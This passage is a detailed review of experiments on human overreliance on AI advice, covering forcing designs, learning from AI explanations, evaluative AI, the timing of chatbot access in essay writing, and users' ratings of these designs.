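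Forcing might therefore be used only for people who need it. Some participants got a random mix of puzzles with no advice, immediate advice, or advice after they had given their own answer. Under time pressure, the people in this mixed group who overrelied more on advice scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice. This analysis was exploratory. Mixing designs can also have side effects, since without time pressure, people in the mixed group overrelied more on immediate advice than people who received it on every puzzle.

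### Questions about an AI's plan

Most forcing experiments involve advice about a single answer, but newer AI tools often produce a plan and then a long piece of writing. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help people notice problems. Their 214 participants reviewed five plans and the texts based on them, all generated by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The texts included an analysis of product reviews and a persuasive essay. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the text.

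Participants first judged whether the plan and text were ready to use. The next step depended on their group:

- **Assumptions** (45 people): They chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in it.
- **What-if** (50 people): They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both** (59 people): They answered the assumption question and then the what-if question.
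- **Control** (60 people): They clicked a button to proceed.

Participants then judged the work again and wrote feedback. If the feedback accepted a plan or text that contained an error, the researchers counted it as overreliance.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only these two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result doesn't establish that either type of question was better than no question.

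A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, conflicted with the raw figures. The assumptions group wrote the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but in the statistical model their odds of writing accurate feedback were less than half the control group's (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). People also did worse on the flawed texts in the raw figures but better in the model. Both reversals would make sense if the model was predicting inaccurate feedback. In that case, the assumption questions would have led to more accurate feedback than the control condition, but the published results leave this unclear.

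Even if the assumption questions did help, this might not be because they made people think about assumptions. GPT-4o had written possible answers to these questions for each step, which directed people to specific assumptions, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. In separate interviews with 12 people, both kinds of question often led participants to inspect steps of the plan that they had passed over.

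### Is interrupting people enough?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in a 2022 blog post that results on forcing functions tend to disappoint her because, if interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, they weren't deliberating in the first place, and the problem starts to look trivial. She also worries that a simple message about stopping to think obscures the different reasons people don't think. She suspects the harder cases are those in which people do deliberate but start from mistaken beliefs.

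She raises three objections to her own reaction. Overreliance on AI matters even if the remedy is dull. A large effect from a simple pause would suggest that researchers have only begun to find what works. It is also better to admit that an interruption caused an improvement than to credit a sophisticated new explanation.

The best reply came from a reader, who pointed out that interrupting yourself isn't easy. The reader recalled arriving at work after a 45-minute drive and realising they had paid no attention to any of it. People on autopilot don't notice that they need to stop, so an outside prompt can interrupt them more reliably than they can interrupt themselves. In medicine, this is also the argument for preferring forcing functions to training.

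The reply answers the criticism that forcing is trivial, but Hullman is right that a pause leaves much of the problem unsolved. In the meal experiment, people still followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions under the forcing designs. Another reader of her post similarly said that stopping to think may be necessary for a better decision but is seldom enough.

In a follow-up comment, Hullman proposed using forcing functions as a baseline. A plain interruption would show how much people improve just by paying attention, and researchers could then test whether a more elaborate design does better. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment comes close to such a baseline, and neither answering first nor asking for the advice did significantly better than waiting.

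## Which designs leave people knowing more afterwards

Forcing designs often leave overall accuracy about the same, but they might still be worthwhile if people learned from the AI's explanations and did better later without the AI. In the best-known test of this, people learned when the AI gave them a relevant fact and left the decision to them, but not when it also recommended an answer, even if they had answered first. Later experiments complicate both results.

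### Learning as a sign of processing

Users may learn a general rule if they work through an AI's reasons, while copying its answer may teach them nothing. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The rule here is that the people in a trial should be similar to the people the claim is about, and a user who understands it can apply it to later claims.

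Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used learning to test whether people process explanations. Many existing measures of mental engagement track things like completed homework over a whole course, so they can't detect what someone does with one explanation. If a person later correctly answers a new question that depends on a fact from the explanation, they probably took that fact in. A lack of learning is weaker evidence that someone didn't process the explanation, because a person can read it carefully, use it and then forget it.

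The idea of withholding the answer came partly from research on navigation. Dey and colleagues compared a map display that showed people where they were with one that also had arrows showing where to turn. People found their way equally well with both, but learned more about their surroundings without the arrows.

### Three questions about each fact

For each question in the nutrition experiments, participants saw two meals and judged which had more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each answer depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions about each of eight facts. The first measured what they already knew, the second came with whatever help the researchers were testing, and the third measured what they had learned. The researchers mixed questions about different facts together.

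Every participant went through three conditions, with the eight facts divided randomly among them. With minimal feedback, people answered the second question alone and then saw only "Correct" or "Not quite". With explanation feedback, they also saw the relevant fact after answering. Earlier research had found that people learned no more from minimal feedback than from no feedback, but learned a good deal from explanation feedback.

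In the third condition, a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant helped people. In the first experiment, it recommended a meal and gave the fact at once. The second experiment used an answer-first design with the same kind of help, and the third experiment used an explanation-only design, in which the assistant gave only the fact.

Gajos and Mamykina measured learning by normalized change, c, which compares a person's share of right answers before and after the help:

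c = (after − before) / (1 − before), if the share rose

c = (after − before) / before, if the share fell

c = 0, if it stayed the same

Someone who got one of three facts right before and two afterwards has a c of (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5, or half the possible improvement. Someone who went from two to one has a c of −0.5. The researchers measured the immediate benefit the same way, but with the second question in place of the third.

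The average score can be positive even if people learned nothing. If a condition covers two facts, someone who goes from one right answer to two scores 1, while someone who goes from two to one scores only −0.5. A person with a steady 70% chance of being right would average about 0.08. The useful comparison is therefore with the average for minimal feedback in the same experiment.

### Better decisions without learning

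| | AI help | Minimal feedback | Explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice with explanation (251 people)** | | | |
| Immediate benefit | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.158 |
| Learning | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| **Answer first (268 people)** | | | |
| Immediate benefit | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.178 |
| Learning | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| **Explanation only (221 people)** | | | |
| Immediate benefit | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.144 |
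| Learning | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's decisions while they were using it. Of the three, only the explanation-only design led people to learn significantly more than minimal feedback did, and they learned about as much from it as from explanation feedback. In the other two experiments, people learned from the facts when they received them as feedback but not when they received them with the AI's recommendation, so the facts weren't too hard to learn.

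The likely reason is that a recommendation lets people skip the explanation. Someone who sees only that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates has to apply that fact by working out which meal contains more milk.

The learning scores of 0.342 for explanation only and 0.206 for advice with explanation aren't directly comparable, because they come from different experiments. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid crowd workers. Minimal feedback was the same in every experiment, but its learning scores still ranged from 0.138 to 0.189. A fairer comparison subtracts each experiment's score for minimal feedback, which leaves 0.204 for explanation only, 0.017 for advice with explanation and −0.036 for answering first. No experiment tested these designs directly against each other.

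Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with a new sample (the paper gives its size as both 270 and 300) and found the same significant differences. All the new participants were volunteers, so the larger share of crowd workers in the original experiment probably doesn't explain why people learned.

### Why answering first may not have taught people anything

Gajos and Mamykina expected people to learn from the answer-first design because earlier work had found that it reduced overreliance. They suggest several reasons why people didn't. Participants may have paid less attention to a fact from an AI than to the same fact in the explanation feedback, which appeared to come from a human expert. Participants may also have treated the AI's fact as optional reading, whereas the feedback told them how they had done. Or they may have accepted or rejected the recommended meal without combining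 the fact with what they already knew.

The third reason fits the results best. In the explanation-only design, people learned the fact even though it also came from an AI and wasn't feedback. If this reason is right, answering first may reduce overreliance by making people think about what they already know, without making them study what the AI tells them.

With the explanation-only design, people high in Need for Cognition had a learning score of 0.388 across the third experiment and its replication, compared with 0.255 for people low in it (p = 0.02). The two groups didn't differ significantly with either kind of feedback.

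The Meal Assistant was always right, although participants were told only that it was right most of the time, so the experiments didn't test what people do with an explanation that supports a wrong answer. The final questions came in the same short session, which took paid participants in the first experiment a median of six minutes, so they didn't measure what anyone remembered the next day. Green arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the recommended answer in the other two. Gajos and Mamykina doubt that the arrows mattered much, because people learned from explanation feedback that had no such emphasis.

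Advice can also teach people when it comes without reasons. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices practised diagnosing cancer from scans while an AI showed them only where a nodule was and how likely it was to be malignant. They later did better on unaided cases than novices who had practised without AI. The paper compares the AI-trained novices to a machine-learning system that learns from labelled examples. In the nutrition experiments, people had AI help with only one question about each fact, which left them little chance to learn this way.

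### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

When someone is choosing between two meals, one fact can be enough to settle the choice. When there are more options, a list of reasons for the AI's answer may leave out what the person has misunderstood. A contrastive explanation shows why the answer is better than a particular alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's answer with the mistake people are most likely to make.

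Participants chose the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable for her. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

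To produce the contrast, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on the unaided choices of crowd workers. Both models score each exercise on its intensity and its fit with the person's goals and preferences, but they weight these factors differently. The first model's top-scoring exercise becomes the advice, and the second model's top-scoring exercise among the rest becomes the likely mistake. A program then uses the expert's weights to find where the two exercises differ, and the language model GPT-4 turns the differences into prose.

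The 628 participants answered five questions alone, 14 under one of five designs and then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14. The table shows accuracy on the last five questions, adjusted for how people did on the first five:

| | Later accuracy without AI | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Advice with ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
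| Answer first, then contrast with own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the likely mistake | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that drew a contrast with the likely mistake than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The advantage over explanations that drew a contrast with a random alternative was less certain (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs.

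People learned significantly more with each of the three contrastive designs than without AI, even though each design recommended an answer, so a recommendation doesn't always stop people from learning. Even ordinary explanations may have helped people learn. The seven-point gain with them was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect (0.03 to 0.57 standard deviations) narrowly excluded zero.

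People also learned in the answer-first version, unlike in the nutrition experiment. The contrast with their own answer may have helped, but the study didn't include an answer-first design with ordinary explanations, so we can't tell whether it did. Having 14 chances to practise weighing the same few considerations may also have helped.

The contrasts did not reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues point out that when the AI was wrong, the alternative was even worse, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and gave reasons for the better one. In the answer-first version, it explained why people's own answer was inferior, which may have cancelled the usual benefit of committing to an answer. While they had help, people were about equally accurate with ordinary explanations (58%) and contrasts with the likely mistake (56%), so measuring only their decisions would not have revealed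 the advantage of the contrasts.

### Choosing the kind of help for each question

If some kinds of help are better for accuracy and others for learning, a system could switch between them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward. For each question, the program chose between no help, explanation only, advice with explanation, and advice on request. It learned from the results of 142 people, using the reward

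reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

The program optimized only for accurate decisions when λ was 0 and only for learning when λ was 1. It also accounted for each person's Need for Cognition and their performance so far.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy version led to more accurate decisions than always giving advice with an explanation. In the first, people high in Need for Cognition scored 75% with it, compared with 59% for unaided people and 71.4% for the AI. However, the program had information on whether the AI was right on each question, and often withheld help when the AI was wrong. A real system wouldn't have this information, so its gains would probably be smaller.

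The learning version was less successful. In the first experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy version, but no more than when they got advice and an explanation every time. In the second experiment, learning did not differ significantly across the six designs. The researchers suspect that 15 practice questions, down from 21, were too few. The explanations also gave facts about exercises but didn't teach people how to weigh one need against another.

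The second experiment also tested the explanation-only design with an AI that made mistakes, which the nutrition experiments had not done. Among people low in Need for Cognition, those who got only explanations learned more than those who also got advice (p = 0.04), but they chose the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong (p = 0.04). In those cases the explanation was true but irrelevant. For example, someone who wanted to become more flexible might read that running would make the most of the intensity they could manage, and so learn something true about running but still make the wrong choice.

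People can think about an explanation, learn from it and still be misled by it, so it is hard to treat overreliance as a sign that someone wasn't thinking. The evidence on who learns is weaker. People high in Need for Cognition benefited more in the nutrition experiments, but in this study the benefit was significant only among people low in it, and the overall test across designs was not significant for either group.

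### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a design he calls evaluative AI. The person picks an option to consider, and the system shows the evidence for and against it but doesn't have to recommend anything. People can compare the evidence for several options this way, whereas an explanation-only design usually gives the reasons behind one hidden answer.

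Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system measured how strongly each feature of a house supported a price level:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price level) / P(feature | the other levels)]

If a feature is twice as common among low-priced houses as among the others, the ratio is 2. The logarithm of that ratio, which is the feature's weight, is positive, so the feature is evidence for a low price, whereas a negative weight would make it evidence against one.

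One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price levels. The AI was wrong on half of the houses. The Brier score here measures error, so lower is better:

| | Brier score | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
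| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 0.30 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for every price level | 0.27 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People made significantly better judgments with evidence for every price level than with either alternative. With only an explanation, they agreed with fewer wrong predictions but also far fewer right ones, and scored no better than when they saw the prediction. In the nutrition experiments, people could easily connect a fact about avocados to one of the meals. In the house-price task, they saw evidence without knowing which price it supported, and Le and colleagues report that they often ignored it and relied on the features of the house.

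At these agreement rates, though, showing the AI's prediction would lead to at least as many right answers if the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price.

A second test found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) had 375 people in Germany estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. People using evaluative AI, which had buttons that revealed the evidence for and against, had the worst average Brier score (0.230). The average was 0.200 without AI and 0.173 with only a recommendation, but none of the differences was significant. About 63% of evaluative AI users opened all the evidence every time. When people described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics,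 compared with 1.6 for those using evaluative AI. The evaluative AI users may have left some of the thinking to the system, even though it never gave them an answer.

Neither experiment measured learning. Benk and Miller (2026) came closer in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, where they asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, in ten training rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. Overall accuracy was similar under every design. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while people who only explored the evidence needed about as much as people without AI.

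All groups became better at telling real themes from false ones between training and test, and the group that explored evidence without a recommendation improved most. Benk and Miller take this as a sign that recommendations discourage people from developing their own judgment, but they don't report testing whether that group improved significantly more than the others. The study also had no final phase without AI, so some of the improvement may come from people getting better at using the tool.

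### When the help goes away

Other experiments from 2026 also take the AI away and measure what people can still do, though they don't repeat the nutrition test. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. AI help improved results at first, but people who lost it after 10 to 15 minutes then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The paper also cites an experiment in which high school students did worse on their own after practising maths with GPT-4, although a version designed to guide them through the work partly prevented this.

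Making people ask for help may not be enough to protect their learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. In the middle part of the session, some of them could give up a few points to see where one object belonged. The help was always right and came with no explanation.

People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute from the first part to the last. The gain was 1.66 for people who could buy help at a higher price and 1.32 for those who could buy it cheaply. The evidence for a difference between the no-AI group and the cheap-help group is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). At the end, all the groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group.

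Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for initial ability and independent effort. They didn't assign people to work alone for longer, though, so those who did may have been more motivated to learn.

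## Early or late access to AI in open-ended reasoning

Wu and colleagues let participants choose when to ask for help, whereas in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) assigned the timing at random. They also used a task with no single right answer, in which participants read conflicting documents and wrote an essay defending a decision. When participants had 10 minutes, those who could use a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it near the end. When they had 30 minutes, those who got it near the end did better, although the evidence for this result is weaker.

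### A decision about polluted water

Each participant played a member of a city council. A company called Hallman had contaminated the town's water and was offering to deal with the problem if the town dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had to accept or reject the offer and explain their reasoning, using only seven documents.

The documents included a leaked company estimate of the cleanup costs, a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a campaign group's pamphlet against the offer and a trade union's resolution supporting it. Another document, an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday, was irrelevant to the decision. Participants had to work out for themselves which documents were relevant and which they could trust.

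The 393 participants were American crowd workers. Some had 10 minutes and others had 30. People in a pilot study with no time limit had taken about 20 minutes. The researchers gave each participant a chatbot for the first third of the allotted time (early access), the last third (late access), all of it or none of it.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with all seven documents loaded. In their own tests, Zhi and colleagues found no case where it misrepresented a document. So the experiment mainly tests how people use accurate help, whereas most experiments on overreliance test whether people catch wrong advice.

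Essays earned a point for each valid argument from a list drawn up in advance, each explicit reference to a document and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers checked those of 100 participants. The model's and researcher's grades matched 94.7% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument.

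Zhi and colleagues also measured how one-sided each essay was by the difference between the number of valid arguments for and against the offer. An essay with five arguments against and one in favour would score 4. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory, earning up to one point per document.

### What changed between 10 and 30 minutes

The averages below adjust for how often participants used language models, their attitudes to them and their confidence in their own critical thinking:

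| | Early access | Access throughout | Late access | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 minutes** | | | | |
| Essay score | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Valid arguments | 3.72 | 3.26 | 2.58 | 3.03 |
| One-sidedness | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.49 |
| Recall | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| **30 minutes** | | | | |
| Essay score | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Valid arguments | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
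| One-sidedness | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Recall | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

The effect of access timing on essay scores clearly depended on how much time people had (p < 0.001 for the interaction).

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot early or throughout scored significantly higher than those who got it late. But neither the early group nor the throughout group scored significantly higher than people without AI, so it isn't certain that the chatbot helped people in a hurry. The late group's low scores partly explain the difference. They got the chatbot with just over three minutes left, and 38% of them said they had barely used it or had avoided it.

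When participants had 30 minutes, the two groups that started without AI scored highest, but no two groups differed significantly. Zhi and colleagues write that access from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time, which overstates this part of the result.

Still, timing probably made some difference. The gap between the two groups that had the chatbot from the start, combined, and the two that began alone is about 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.4. A gap that large would be unlikely if timing had no effect. But this is a rough calculation from the published averages, and we chose the comparison after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

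The evidence is firmer on how much people gained from the extra 20 minutes. The added time raised scores by 3.91 points with late access, 3.01 without AI, 1.22 with access throughout and 0.71 with early access.

Valid arguments account for only part of these differences. With 30 minutes, the late group scored 1.26 points more than the early group but made only 0.69 more valid arguments. The other 0.57 points came from references, judgments of sources and fewer penalties. The scoring deducts as much for a writing error as it adds for a valid argument, so a hurried writer can lose points for reasons that have little to do with critical thinking.

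### Memory and one-sided argument

With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 2.03 on recall, compared with 2.99 for people without AI, a statistically significant difference of about one document out of seven. People with early access also scored lower, at 2.23, but that difference was less certain (p < 0.1). With only 10 minutes, every group remembered about two documents, so people who had the chatbot throughout remembered hardly any more when they had three times as long.

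They also judged the trustworthiness of fewer sources correctly, at 34.0% compared with 44.3% for people without AI. However, the timing of access made no significant difference on a short true-or-false test of facts from the documents. The chatbot doesn't seem to have left people misinformed about the case, but they had a weaker grasp of what each document was about and how far to trust it.

With 30 minutes, people with late access wrote significantly less one-sided essays than people without AI (3.42 compared with 4.41), a benefit that the essay score does not capture. The two groups made about the same number of valid arguments. If every valid argument counts as either for or against the offer, these averages imply about 0.9 arguments per essay for the less favoured side with late access and about 0.4 without AI.

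People who had the chatbot throughout had a similarly low one-sidedness score, 3.34, but mostly because they made fewer arguments overall. The same calculation gives only about 0.5 arguments for the less favoured side.

Zhi and colleagues saved each essay just before late access began to see what changed afterwards. Of the 48 people who had late access and 30 minutes to work, 15 made their essays less one-sided in the last 10 minutes. Eight of these had argued only against the offer, and they added an average of 2.22 arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One participant had already decided and written the essay, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the $19 million. The reply listed pros and cons, and the participant added several of the pros in similar words.

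This could be a real check on a person's reasoning or a paragraph added for completeness. The essay score doesn't show which, and the study doesn't report whether anyone changed their decision.

Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking did not differ significantly with the timing of access, so they probably did not notice these effects.

### Does early help narrow what people consider?

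Zhi and colleagues suggest that early AI text acts as an anchor, so that a summary read in the first few minutes settles which documents, ideas and sides of the argument seem worth pursuing, and people don't look much further. This could happen even to careful users. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start mostly said they used it to check facts, clarify points or summarise documents, and only 12% to 14% of them pasted any of its text into their essays.

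The activity logs fit this account. Among people given 30 minutes, those without AI looked at an average of 3.63 documents while writing, compared with 2.42 for those who had the chatbot throughout. The early-access group is an especially useful test because, like the late-access group, it had 20 minutes without the chatbot. The late group had that time at the start and benefited from it much more than the early group, which had it after the chatbot closed.

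The researchers also counted each person's unique arguments, meaning valid arguments that did not appear in the chatbot's replies to that person. The 30-minute groups made more of these than the 10-minute groups. The difference was 2.10 arguments without AI and 1.80 with late access, but only 0.28 with early access and 0.07 with access throughout.

This last measure exaggerates the effect because it leaves out any argument the chatbot also gave, even if the person would have found it unaided. People without AI received no replies, so all their arguments counted as unique. Total valid arguments are a fairer measure, and they show a weaker version of the same pattern. The extra time added about 2.1 arguments without AI and 2.7 with late access, compared with 0.8 with early access and 1.2 with access throughout.

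A shortage of arguments in the chatbot's replies can't be the whole explanation either. With 30 minutes and access throughout, the replies contained an average of 6.73 valid arguments, but people used only 4.42 in their essays. Perhaps they felt finished once they had a reasonable summary, which would also explain why they went back to the documents less and remembered fewer of them. It is hard to separate reduced effort from anchoring here. The experiment also had no group that began with a human-written summary, so any ready-made overview might have the same effect.

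### Trying first in mathematics

Trying problems alone first also helped in a study of learning. In the first experiment of *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), about 1,200 people received practice problems like those on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and were later tested on similar problems without help. Some tried each practice problem before seeing the answer, while others saw the answer first. Within each group, some saw only the correct answer and others also saw an explanation from GPT-4.

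Kumar and colleagues found that people learned more from explanations than from answers alone. Explanations helped most when people had tried the problem first, but they still helped people who read them before trying.

Trying first also helped people who saw only the correct answer, according to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a summary on an education company's blog, so the benefit may have little to do with AI. The test was also narrow, with two practice problems, a one-minute break and two test problems. The study had no group that learned from ordinary textbook explanations, according to The Decoder's *From AI to A+*.

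In a second experiment, some of GPT-4's explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. Kumar and colleagues found that people learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from the correct answer alone. A flawed explanation can still teach a usable method, at least in mathematics, where the method is easy to separate from the arithmetic.

The results of both this study and the essay experiment favour working alone first, but only the mathematics test measured what people could do afterwards without AI. Most participants in the essay experiment had AI available while doing the scored work, so their scores can't show whether anyone became a better reasoner.

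### Ideas for a health claim

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of ideas supporting a health claim, such as the claim that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the rest first had to write at least three ideas of their own. The study thus applied an answer-first design to a task with many possible answers. The task was closer to finding arguments for one side than to creative writing, although Zhi and colleagues describe the study as creative writing.

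People who began alone ended with an average of 5.57 ideas, compared with 3.87 for people who had GPT-4 from the start, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). The ideas of those who began alone shared significantly less wording with GPT-4's, with an overlap score of 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the other group. There was no significant difference between the groups in how varied each person's ideas were.

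The design almost guaranteed the lower overlap that Qin and colleagues take as a sign of originality. People who began alone wrote three ideas, more than half of their average final list, before they saw any AI text. The overlap score also tends to rise with the number of AI ideas a person requests, and people who had GPT-4 from the start had more opportunity to request them. Nobody rated the quality of the ideas.

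People who began alone also felt more in control of the work and more confident in their creativity. Using a statistical model, Qin and colleagues argue that feeling more in control strengthened people's sense of ownership, which made them more confident and led them to produce more ideas. This explanation differs from anchoring because it concerns motivation rather than what people consider. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so producing more ideas could equally have made them more confident.

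### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Delaying access is hard to enforce when people can open a chatbot at any time, and it seems to be a poor choice when they are in a hurry. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) proposes leaving access open and showing writers how much the AI has influenced them.

They first asked 47 people to write two pieces about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion and one without. For the analytical piece, the suggestion was a complete answer, and people who saw it wrote text that was measurably closer to it in wording, sentence structure and tone. For the creative piece, the suggestion was only an outline, and people's text moved closer to it only in tone. The complete answer may have been more influential, but the type of task could also explain the difference. Of the 37 people who said they had used a suggestion, 22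 said it gave them direction and 10 mentioned its wording.

The proposed interface is a text editor with a side panel. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and as they type, bars in the panel show how similar their draft is to that text. Welzel and Vincent suggest that the bars could work as a "lightweight cognitive forcing mechanism", because they prompt writers to reflect briefly without stopping them from writing.

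So far only four students have tried it. One worked to push the bars down. Another concluded from them that there was room to rely on the AI more, a reasonable response but not one that a designer worried about overreliance would want. Welzel and Vincent did not measure whether the bars improved anyone's writing or reasoning.

The bars may also miss the problem that Zhi and colleagues describe. Someone who reads an AI summary, paraphrases two of its points and never opens the remaining documents could have a low similarity score. A panel listing the sources and opposing arguments that a draft hasn't used would address that more directly. For people short of time, Zhi and colleagues suggest offering several AI answers based on different sets of sources.

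### What stronger models might change

The experiments on timing used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. No study has repeated the essay experiment with a newer model, so the effects of newer models can only be inferred.

With a stronger model, essay scores would probably rise most for people in a hurry. The model could supply a fuller set of arguments in one reply, so even late access might be useful with three minutes left.

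It is less clear that a better model would help people who have 30 minutes. GPT-4o's summaries were already accurate, and people who had it throughout used fewer arguments than it gave them, so a model that made fewer errors or offered more arguments might not improve their essays. It could worsen their recall, since better summaries would give them even less reason to open the documents.

A strong model could also write the whole essay, and its essay might outscore any participant's if scoring counts arguments and references. Few people pasted in GPT-4o's text, but more might if it were clearly better than their own. The essay score would then mostly measure the model's ability, and researchers would need to test participants' recall, or ask them about the decision with the chatbot switched off, to find out what they had thought about.

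## What users say about a design and what they do with it

Ratings from the meal experiment show a much weaker link between reducing overreliance and being disliked than Buçinca and colleagues reported. Their report is largely why forcing designs have a reputation for reducing overreliance but annoying people. Other experiments suggest that how much people like or trust a design is a poor guide to how well they do with it.

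### Ratings in the meal experiment

After each block of meals, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | No AI | Simple explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

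Users' ratings of forcing designs and simple explanations differed significantly only on complexity. People trusted the AI a little less with forcing and were a little less keen to use it, but chance could explain both results. They found the task no harder, and they liked the forcing designs significantly more than working without AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly on any rating, so the experiment can't show that the most effective one was the least popular.

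Later accounts tend to make the dislike sound stronger. For example, Ghosh and colleagues write that people often perceived the most effective designs as "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". The questionnaire covered only one of these three complaints, complexity.

The claim of a trade-off therefore rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it more or were keener to use it found the right ingredient less often, while those who found the task harder did so more often. Buçinca and colleagues had expected something like this, because careful thinking can improve a decision while feeling unpleasant. They cite a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students thought they learned more from passive teaching but actually learned more from active teaching.

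However, these correlations may reflect differences between people rather than between designs. Participants gave their ratings after seeing three wrong suggestions in each block. Someone who noticed that the AI had missed the rice had good reason to trust it less, whichever design they were using. People who were keener to use the system also found the right ingredient less often when the AI was right. A trade-off over catching errors doesn't explain that. Perhaps people who were worse at the task valued the AI's help more.

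There is better evidence of dislike among people high in Need for Cognition:

| | High, simple explanation | High, forcing | Low, simple explanation | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Found the task difficult | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |

With forcing, the high group trusted the AI significantly less and was significantly less keen to use it, while the low group's ratings didn't change significantly. The paper also reports that the high group found forcing more complex, but the averages it gives for that group are identical to those for all participants, probably because of a copying error.

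Buçinca and colleagues again analysed the two groups separately, but the change in keenness to use the system differed between them by 0.44 points. Judging from the published test results, that is about twice its standard error. This is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference than the experiment gives for performance, though it concerns only one of several ratings.

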